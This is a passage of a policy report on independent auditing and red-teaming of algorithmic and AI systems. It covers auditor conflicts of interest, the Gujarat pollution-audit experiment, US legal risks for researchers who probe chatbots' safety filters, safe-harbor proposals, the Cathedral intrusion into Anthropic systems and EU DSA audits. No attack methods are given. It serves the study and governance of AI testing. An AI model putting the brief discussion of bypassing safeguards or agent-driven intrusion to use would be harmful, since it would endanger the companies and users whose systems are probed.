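
Before the law existed, two hiring-software companies had commissioned audits of their own products, on different terms. pymetrics, which assessed candidates through online games, paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to examine its software. The researchers had access to the source code and were free to publish what they found. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published in 2021, reported that the company had correctly implemented its test for the four-fifths rule. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. The right to publish protected the researchers from having a bad result suppressed, but pymetrics had still chosen the auditor, helped to set the audit's narrow question and helped to write the paper.

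HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and kept more control over publication than pymetrics did. It released the report on its own website in January 2021 and asked readers to accept conditions on sharing it. ORCAA had examined one ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, but HireVue's announcement gave the impression that its products in general had passed a fairness audit. Less is public about the fee and contract than in the pymetrics case, so outsiders have little basis for judging how free ORCAA was to disagree with HireVue.

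Neither case proves that payment changed a finding. To learn whether payment affects findings, someone would have to compare audits done under different payment rules and check all their findings against the truth.

### An experiment on pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator. The scheme already had safeguards that reformers often propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

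The plants still chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This gap suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

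- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" might happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

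The other plants continued under the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of them, so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

False reporting was routine under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but 59% of the backchecks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just under the limit, as if the auditors had chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

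The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Firms that audited plants under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, which makes it unlikely that the reform had merely attracted more honest auditors. The new rules did not end the cheating, and suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to how the regulator punished violations.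 It seldom shut off power to plants slightly over the limit but often did so to those at more than ten times the limit.

Legislators cannot learn from the experiment which part of the reform to copy, because the plants received all the parts together. Accuracy pay may have mattered, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but every auditor under the new rules got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. An auditor on a higher fee could just keep the extra money if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor whose readings were checked would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose their auditors. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors.

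### What AI auditors could borrow from Gujarat

New York could adopt much of this. Its employers can shop for a cheap or lenient auditor, as Gujarat's plants could. The city could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on employers that use hiring software. It could also run backchecks, in which a second auditor uses the original hiring records to recalculate an impact ratio and see whether the first left out unfavorable rows. The city would need a right to obtain those records from vendors, which it does not have now.

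Audits of frontier models are harder to check. Gujarat's inspectors could return to the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer, and two honest teams may reach different answers. In the auditing games described earlier, capable investigators often missed faults that other people had planted. A backcheck that found something new would therefore not show that the first auditor had lied. A regulator that docked pay for every disagreement might also teach auditors to copy one another. A partial substitute would be to occasionally give auditors a model with a planted fault and pay them for finding it. That would reward skill and effort, but only in finding the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.

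Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. In the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, while 11 firms produced all the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues could attribute to an auditor. The pool for frontier models is even smaller, and a new team may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know a client takes a lot of effort. A regulator could choose an auditor for several years and make it hard for the company to dismiss that auditor. Measures that deal only with money can still let the developer decide whom to invite. Examples are the fee rule in Illinois's audit law and the refusal of payment by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

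Accurate reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to cut off a plant's electricity. Under Local Law 144, a truthful impact ratio of 0.6 brings no penalty. Before honest auditing could have a similar effect in New York, the city would have to set a minimum ratio, or at least pass low ratios to the agencies that enforce discrimination law. It would also have to find the employers that avoid audits. About three in ten of Gujarat's eligible plants filed no audit in a given year, and changing how auditors were chosen and paid did not significantly affect that share.

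## Testing without permission and the safe harbor proposal

Auditors whom a company neither chose nor pays avoid the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed. But most of them work through ordinary user accounts, which the company can close, and under the company's terms of service, which it can ask a court to enforce.

### Disputes with Facebook and X

In 2020, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out most of this targeting information. The researchers' project, the NYU Ad Observatory, used the copies to study how advertisers chose their audiences and to find political ads missing from the archive.

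Facebook told the researchers behind the Ad Observer browser extension to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. They also lost access to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking popular posts that they used for other research. Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had never agreed to it, and that it had to act under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had harvested data on tens of millions of people. Facebook therefore had grounds to worry about researchers who collect data, but its case against Ad Observer was weak. The researchers said that advertisers were the only outsiders whose details they collected. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the code and found that it did not gather friends' posts or information.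 Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the order did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, used a similar method on Instagram, which Facebook also owned. About 1,500 volunteers installed an add-on that recorded which posts appeared in their feeds, and AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook disputed the finding. In May 2021 it told the group that the project broke Instagram's ban on automated data collection. It also said the project broke European privacy law, because the feeds contained posts by people who had not volunteered. AlgorithmWatch says that its server deleted those people's data on arrival. The group closed the project that July because it took Facebook's remark about "more formal engagement" as a threat to sue. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

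X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, after it published reports in 2023 accusing X of tolerating hate speech and misinformation. X alleged that CCDH had collected posts automatically, in breach of X's terms, and had used another organisation's login to a service that analyses X's data. It also said CCDH had chosen posts selectively to frighten off advertisers. X said it was protecting its users' data, but the damages it sought were for lost advertising revenue.

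Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its criticism. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, had argued in a brief that companies should not be able to use contract claims to recover for damage to their reputation. A company that sues for defamation generally has to show that the criticism was false, which X's contract claim would not have required. X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes a hearing in autumn 2026 at which one appeal judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had been reported by early December.

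These disputes can discourage researchers whom no company has contacted. In a 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, respondents reported more than 100 projects on X that they had cancelled, suspended or moved to another platform. Many feared a lawsuit, but X had also ended free access to its data, so the survey does not show how many projects legal fears alone would have stopped.

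Privacy is a weaker objection to testing chatbots than to studying social media, because testers usually see only the replies to their own prompts. But companies can close off chatbots more easily. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that many social media posts are public, whereas a leading chatbot requires an account and its answers to other people are private. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.

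### What American law allows

A researcher with an ordinary account probably breaks her contract with a developer if she writes prompts designed to make its chatbot give advice that the developer forbids. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the testing that had already exposed flaws in their models. The developer can close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract, but to win damages it would have to prove a loss that the law compensates.

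The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is more alarming, because it makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms was enough to violate the act. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two of the Northeastern University researchers who later audited pymetrics, challenged the law in court because they wanted to test recruitment sites for discrimination by creating fake job seekers and employers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself violate the act. The ruling came from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

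The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held that people exceed authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files or folders, and not when they use permitted access for a forbidden reason. It left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a written policy can too.

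The researcher has a good argument that her access was authorized, since the developer gave her an account and the chatbot accepted her prompts. The developer might reply that its safety filter was a barrier and that she bypassed it. Longpre and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI tried to have part of the New York Times's copyright suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence. The researcher's position is weaker if the developer bans her and she opens another account. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it.

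In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, which it defined as testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Companies can still sue, because the CFAA itself gives the right to sue to anyone who suffers certain kinds of loss, generally of at least $5,000 in a year, and the department cannot waive that right. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it.

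The policy may also leave out much AI research. For example, a chatbot that gives worse advice to women has a flaw, but arguably not a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, welcomes the policy but warns in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

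Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions, and security researchers already have one. For the 2024 round, researchers asked for another to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The office accepted that the research was valuable but refused the request. It found that the obstacles they described, such as account bans and limits on use, came from companies' control over their own services and not from section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them.

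The refusal may do researchers little harm, because they need no exemption if writing an awkward prompt does not get around a technical measure. But the office did not promise that a court would read the law this way, and it could do nothing about account bans, which were the more common problem.

### The legal and technical safe harbors

Longpre and his 22 co-authors asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises. In the legal one, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their testing as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim under section 1201 of the DMCA and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researchers, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith.

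The other promise, called a technical safe harbor, covers researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal against suspensions and restore wrongly suspended accounts. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Edelson and McCoy needed this kind of protection. Facebook locked them out but never sued them, so a promise not to sue would not have restored their access.

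Both promises would cover tests of anything that a company's usage policy forbids a model to produce, from hate speech to false information. In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company has listed as in scope
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming other users
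- leave other people's data alone and, if a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

Longpre and colleagues think it most important that a company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company would have had to rely on its goodwill to stay protected.

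The paper compares the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into another person's account. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcing their usage policies, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. After seeing a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, but the researchers thought the new wording still left some doubt about what it covered.

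"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that some good-faith researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, without warning or explanation after he showed that its image generator could closely reproduce copyrighted pictures. It gave suspended users no refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also warned in its terms that "we're going to come find You" if a user's deliberate infringement cost the company money.

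Longpre and colleagues show that bans happened but not how often, and they give few details of other suspensions, to protect the people involved. Their account of how the threat of suspension affects research comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. They report that researchers choose safer topics, wait for someone else to go first or share sensitive findings only with friends. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who gave up on such research, which would tend to hide the worst effects. But people who have had trouble with a company are also more likely to join a campaign for protection.

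### Why not let companies choose the researchers?

Several companies already offered selected researchers free credits, deeper access or an early look at a model. Longpre and colleagues welcome these programs but do not think they can replace independent testing, because the companies decide who gets in. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Rejected applicants often heard nothing, so they could not tell whether a company had turned them down because of their skills, a backlog or the question they wanted to ask.

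A technical safe harbor could let universities or non-profits, rather than AI companies, choose which researchers get access. These institutions would approve researchers in advance, give them identifiable access keys, and be responsible for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues point to an arrangement in which the University of Michigan acted as intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Companies would no longer have to review every application, but a company could still keep out critics by agreeing to work only with friendly institutions.

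Alternatively, companies could keep suspending suspicious accounts but let researchers appeal, preferably to an independent reviewer. This would suit researchers without university backing. But it would be slower, and a ban in the middle of an experiment can ruin the results even if the company later reverses it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written by many of the same people, deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. In ordinary software security, researchers have established ways to report a bug and agree on a date for publishing it. People who found flaws in AI models often did not know whom to tell, or whether the company considered the problem a flaw. The paper proposes a standard report form that would record, among other things, the version of the system, what happened and how to reproduce it. Companies would accept reports on a much wider range of problems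 than security bugs and would protect the people who sent them.

The paper also calls for a centre to pass flaw reports on to everyone affected. A trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on competing chatbots, and many other products may run on the same model. Telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed, but telling everyone at once may help attackers before the flaw is fixed. The centre could warn developers privately and set a common date for publication. Regular reports would also leave a record outside the company of when it learned about a flaw, which uninvited auditors otherwise can't establish.

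### What companies and governments have adopted

HackerOne (2026) made the most direct attempt to put the idea into practice when it launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. HackerOne runs programs in which companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. A client that adopts the framework agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue researchers for it, to grant them limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support them if others sue over authorised work.

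The framework meets Longpre and colleagues' main condition, since HackerOne tells clients that they should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. Clients also cannot withdraw protection retroactively after a disagreement. But they have to opt in to the AI framework, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research is on by default for new programs. Adopting the framework does not widen the list of systems that outsiders may test, so a company could display the badge and leave its main model off the list. HackerOne's announced commitments do not include an appeal against account bans. The announcement named Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but did not name any company that had adopted the framework.

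Frontier developers mostly still set their own rules for outside testing. OpenAI invites good-faith reports of security flaws and pays for some of them. It also runs a network of outside testers, but CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members and commissions their work, which for some may be as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, allows researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. They must notify the company before going public, though Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded a program that lets vetted security professionals test its strongest models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic chooses these testers,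 who can learn things that no ordinary customer could.

Legislation has moved more slowly. In the US Congress, versions of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have protected researchers who collect public posts automatically, provided they followed privacy rules, but none became law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for research on AI safety. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a promise to researchers.

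Some tests need a change in criminal law, because a company cannot give anyone permission to commit a crime. In many countries it is illegal to generate sexual images of children, even to test whether a model will do it. In November 2025 the UK government proposed legal protection for authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, so that they could check whether models can generate these images. The proposal covers only approved bodies and this one kind of harm.

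### Anthropic, Cathedral and the limits of good faith

In October 2026, Anthropic fell out with a security startup called Cathedral over a test conducted under Anthropic's bug-reporting program. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a draft Cathedral report that the Washington Post had reviewed. Cathedral wrote that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way into sensitive internal systems through other companies' business software, and that they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and staff messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

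Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that also draws on the Post. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that staff cut off access the same day.

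One way to assess the dispute is against the duties that Longpre and colleagues would place on researchers. One difficulty is that HackerOne's framework covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and Cathedral went through software made by others. Even a generous promise from Anthropic could not have stopped those suppliers from objecting.

The duty to leave other people's data alone is harder to apply. A tester may need to open one file to prove that a flaw is real, but not a whole folder of salaries. The public does not know how much Cathedral opened or when it stopped, though Cathedral and Anthropic do. If Anthropic is right that Cathedral concealed part of its activity, the concealment would be the clearest breach, because a company cannot repair the damage or warn the people affected if it does not know what the tester did.

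Testers can find important flaws even when they break the rules or have something to gain. Cathedral sells security tools, so the publicity was useful to it, and Yildirim adds that one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But many people who look for bugs want money or attention, and the flaw seems to have been real. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the report for the Post, thought that Cathedral had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

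Anthropic made the accusation and also had reason to be embarrassed, so it is a poor judge of Cathedral's good faith. HackerOne advises parties who cannot agree to look to established best practice, but Cathedral already says that it did. Settling the dispute would take an independent reviewer with the power to read both companies' logs, and none of the voluntary schemes described here provides one. But the case is a poor argument against protecting people who test chatbots, because someone who studies a model's answers through her own account does not enter anyone's personnel files.

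### Whether a safe harbor would shelter misuse

Companies ban accounts partly to stop crime. Yildirim mentions a hacker who reportedly used agents powered by DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code to break into more than 100 business websites. A researcher testing whether Claude will help with hacking may at first type the same requests as such a hacker.

Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, which they would have to justify afterwards. The hacker harmed other people and reported nothing to the developer, so he would have no defence. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court hears the case after the event and can look at everything that happened. It works less well for account bans, which companies use to stop harm while it is still going on. If a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, the company cannot take them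 back when it learns that the person was not a researcher.

The proposal leaves room for this, since it asks companies only for reasonable efforts and would let them suspend an account first and review the case later. Companies could also require advance approval for the most dangerous tests, such as those involving biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. That would bring back some of the gatekeeping the proposal was meant to end, but it seems justified where one mistake could do serious harm. Advance approval is much harder to justify for tests of political bias, medical advice or copied pictures. Southen's experiments with film images did not endanger anyone, so the risk of bioweapons is not a good reason to ban people like him.

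### Protection without new access

A safe harbor protects testers' use of the access they already have, which for uninvited testers is usually black-box access. Southen could show that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures, but not which pictures the company had trained it on or whether the company's managers knew of the problem. Protection from lawsuits and bans also would not pay for the many queries it takes to find a rare failure.

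Companies can also reduce outsiders' access without suing or banning anyone. In September 2021 the news organisation The Markup reported that Facebook had changed its news feed code in a way that interfered with Ad Observer and The Markup's own monitoring tool. Facebook said the change was not intended to block researchers. Its parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle in 2024. A promise not to sue or ban researchers would not have prevented either decision.

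Longpre and colleagues accept this limit and describe the technical safe harbor as a precondition for earlier, deeper or subsidised access. An outsider who wants to see what a company does not show its customers needs either the company's agreement or a legal right, such as the one the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers.

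## Data access and audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the access right for algorithmic systems with the longest practical record. The act's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must pay for an independent audit every year and give outside researchers access to data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services these rules cover and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

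The act covers the algorithms inside a listed service, such as the recommender system behind a TikTok feed, but not AI models as such. ChatGPT is a partial exception, because the Commission added it to the list in August 2026 as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In a talk summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called this label odd and explained that the act has no category for very large AI services. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties for listed services, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The Commission's powers over the models themselves come from a different law, the AI Act.

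### A yearly audit at the platform's expense

Article 37 requires an audit of each listed service's compliance with the act at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do for audits of hiring software in New York. But it must give the auditor all relevant data, allow access to its premises and answer questions. European Commission rules extend this access to IT systems and to explanations of how the algorithms work and interact. The New York auditors had to bargain with vendors for much less access.

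An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the 12 months before it, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. Its fee can't depend on the result. The same firm may audit the same service for up to ten years in a row. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent routine misreporting, so rotation after ten years is unlikely to achieve much by itself.

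For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who could not examine something, or could not reach a conclusion, must explain why. If the overall opinion is anything less than positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to produce a plan. The company may reject a recommendation, but must justify doing so and say what it will do instead.

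The company must publish the report and its plan within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators get the full text and the reasons for each removal, so the company can't use a trade secret claim to hide a conclusion from the Commission.

### What the auditors reported

Companies published the second round of audits in late November and early December 2025, although reports for the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX were missing. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 19 services with a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, another pornography site, received a fully positive one. The Commission had dropped Stripchat from its list earlier in 2025.

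Nineteen negative opinions sound damning, but the results for individual duties were much better:

| Conclusions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Readers learn little from the overall opinion, because a service that fails one minor duty gets the same grade as one that fails to protect children. The trend is also hard to interpret. Companies may have complied better in the second year, or auditors may have become more lenient, and the DSA has no backchecks like Gujarat's to show which. The percentages in Compact, which come from the accounting firm KPMG, add up to 100 in both years, so they don't show how often auditors declined to reach a conclusion, and finding that out requires going through the reports one by one.

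A company can influence an audit's scope through its own risk assessment. Each listed service has to assess the "systemic risks" it creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children, and the auditor then examines that assessment. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images of people that its chatbot, Grok, allegedly generated without their consent. Yet *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that X's 2026 risk assessment discussed such images mainly as something that people make elsewhere. An auditor can criticise an omission like this, but has to notice it first. Scott and Jahangir also warn that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

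Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined selected audit reports on three duties concerning algorithms: limits on profiling children, transparency about recommender systems, and limits on using sensitive data to target ads. They note that little is known about how effectively the audits check compliance with such duties. An auditor could check whether a company profiles children by reading its policy, inspecting its code, or opening test accounts in children's names and recording the ads, and a company might pass the policy check but fail the one using test accounts.

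Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But FTI could not make Pornhub change its policy, because only the Commission can impose a fine or issue an order in response to a negative finding.

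### Asking a platform for public data

Article 40 gives researchers two rights of access to data. The simpler one covers data anyone can see on the service, such as politicians' posts. Researchers could copy this data by hand, but they need it in bulk and, where possible, in real time. They apply directly to the company, which decides whether they qualify. They don't have to work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests and studying a systemic risk in the EU.

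Approval rates have risen at some companies. *Open Sesame* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) reports that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. These figures come from the companies, which did not give common reasons for rejections. At X, about three-quarters of applications failed, according to Bruns. Researchers who reported their experiences to a tracking project waited an average of 69 days for a decision from X, 32 from TikTok and 13 from YouTube, but these averages are based on only 17, 13 and 3 applications, respectively.

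Researchers whose applications succeed may still get less access than they need. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin non-profit, complained to the Commission that TikTok gave non-profits only a "clean room", a closed computing environment that limits what they can analyse, while offering other researchers better access. The group found no other platform that treated applicants differently based on where they worked. Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, also reports complaints about restrictive quotas and about X charging academics hundreds of dollars a month.

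Democracy Reporting International also took X to court. It applied in April 2024 for data on political debate before Germany's federal election, and X did not refuse until November. The group sued in February 2025, the month of the election. According to a copy of the report on TooLongDidntRead, the court ruled that X should have granted access. X then refused the group's request for data on Hungary's election, and a Berlin court held that the group should have sued in Ireland, where X has its EU base. The group won on appeal, but one of its researchers, Duncan Allen, questioned whether it was worth going to court over every application. Peers notes that the EU's own courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the act against the largest platforms. A ruling on that question could make such cases easier or harder.

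### Applying for data that a platform keeps private

The second right covers non-public data, including records of what people actually saw in their feeds. Researchers could not use it until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules, known as a delegated act, came into force. Here a public authority judges the application, in a procedure with up to eight steps:

1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough. If not, she works out which private data she needs, with help from a catalogue that each company must publish.
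2. She applies through an EU website to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the act. She can choose the coordinator in her own country or the one where the company has its EU base.
3. If she applies at home, the coordinator there gives a preliminary opinion and forwards the application.
4. The coordinator in the company's country makes the decision, normally within 80 working days.
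5. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lets the company suggest how to provide access, but the coordinator does not have to agree.
6. The company has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so on two grounds: that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.
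7. If they still disagree, they may go to mediation. A company that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing at all may have to challenge the request in court, and the Irish law firm Matheson warns that the deadlines are tight.
8. The two sides sign any agreements they need and the researcher gets access. The coordinator can withdraw it if she stops meeting the conditions.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions that the applicant has to meet at the fourth step. She must:

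- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose her funding
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- need these data, for this period, for her research
- be studying systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them
- promise to publish her results free of charge.

Companies' objections about trade secrets could matter most in studies of algorithms. A company may well regard the design of its recommender system as its most valuable secret, and many researchers want to understand that design. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) argue in *Seeing in the dark* that the access right should be read broadly, to include data about a platform's systems. Researchers have also asked for the results of companies' internal experiments on new features, which might show that managers knew about a harm. It is still unclear how far coordinators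 will let companies resist such requests.

### The first year of applications

National coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media companies. In mid-September, nearly 11 months after the system opened, Bruns reported that coordinators had not approved any.

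Researchers have also made far fewer requests than they predicted. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next* reports that 103 researchers surveyed by the Irish regulator planned a total of 602 requests in the first 12 months. At that pace, they would have made about 340 by the May count, seven times as many as all the coordinators together had received. Some researchers may be waiting to see whether other requests succeed.

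Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one refusal. Their team, two computer scientists and a lawyer at Dutch universities, wanted to know how paid influencers and live-streaming had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for TikTok posts that were public but hard to collect, and for private data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied on the day the application website opened. The Irish regulator rejected their request on 19 February 2026, after finding problems with five of the seven points it assessed.

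One problem was that they had submitted proof of their university jobs in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept. More substantially, they had not done enough to justify the data and time period they wanted, to show that they could keep the data secure, or to explain what they would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame because they had written something like a grant proposal when the regulator needed a case that could survive a challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and data-protection staff from the start. But two members of the team had already taken part in a pilot for this procedure, and the Irish regulator issued its guidance for applicants only in February, the month it refused them. If people with their experience fail on five points, a small research group without its own lawyers has a poor chance of approval.

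TikTok had no part in the decision. Since a regulator now decides on researchers' requests, a company can't turn down a critic for asking a question it dislikes, but the regulator can become a bottleneck. Ireland's regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 listed services in 2025.

Companies can still make applications harder by saying little about what data they hold. *The Great Data Standoff* (Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues) describes the resulting deadlock, where researchers must request specific data without knowing what exists. Companies' data catalogues should solve this, but Klinger and colleagues found that only a few contained meaningful information. They cite XNXX's catalogue as a good, if incomplete, example and Meta's as a bad one. Funding can cause another deadlock, because applicants must show that they have it, while funders often want to know that a project has its data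 before they pay for it.

### The fine on X and the cases against Meta and TikTok

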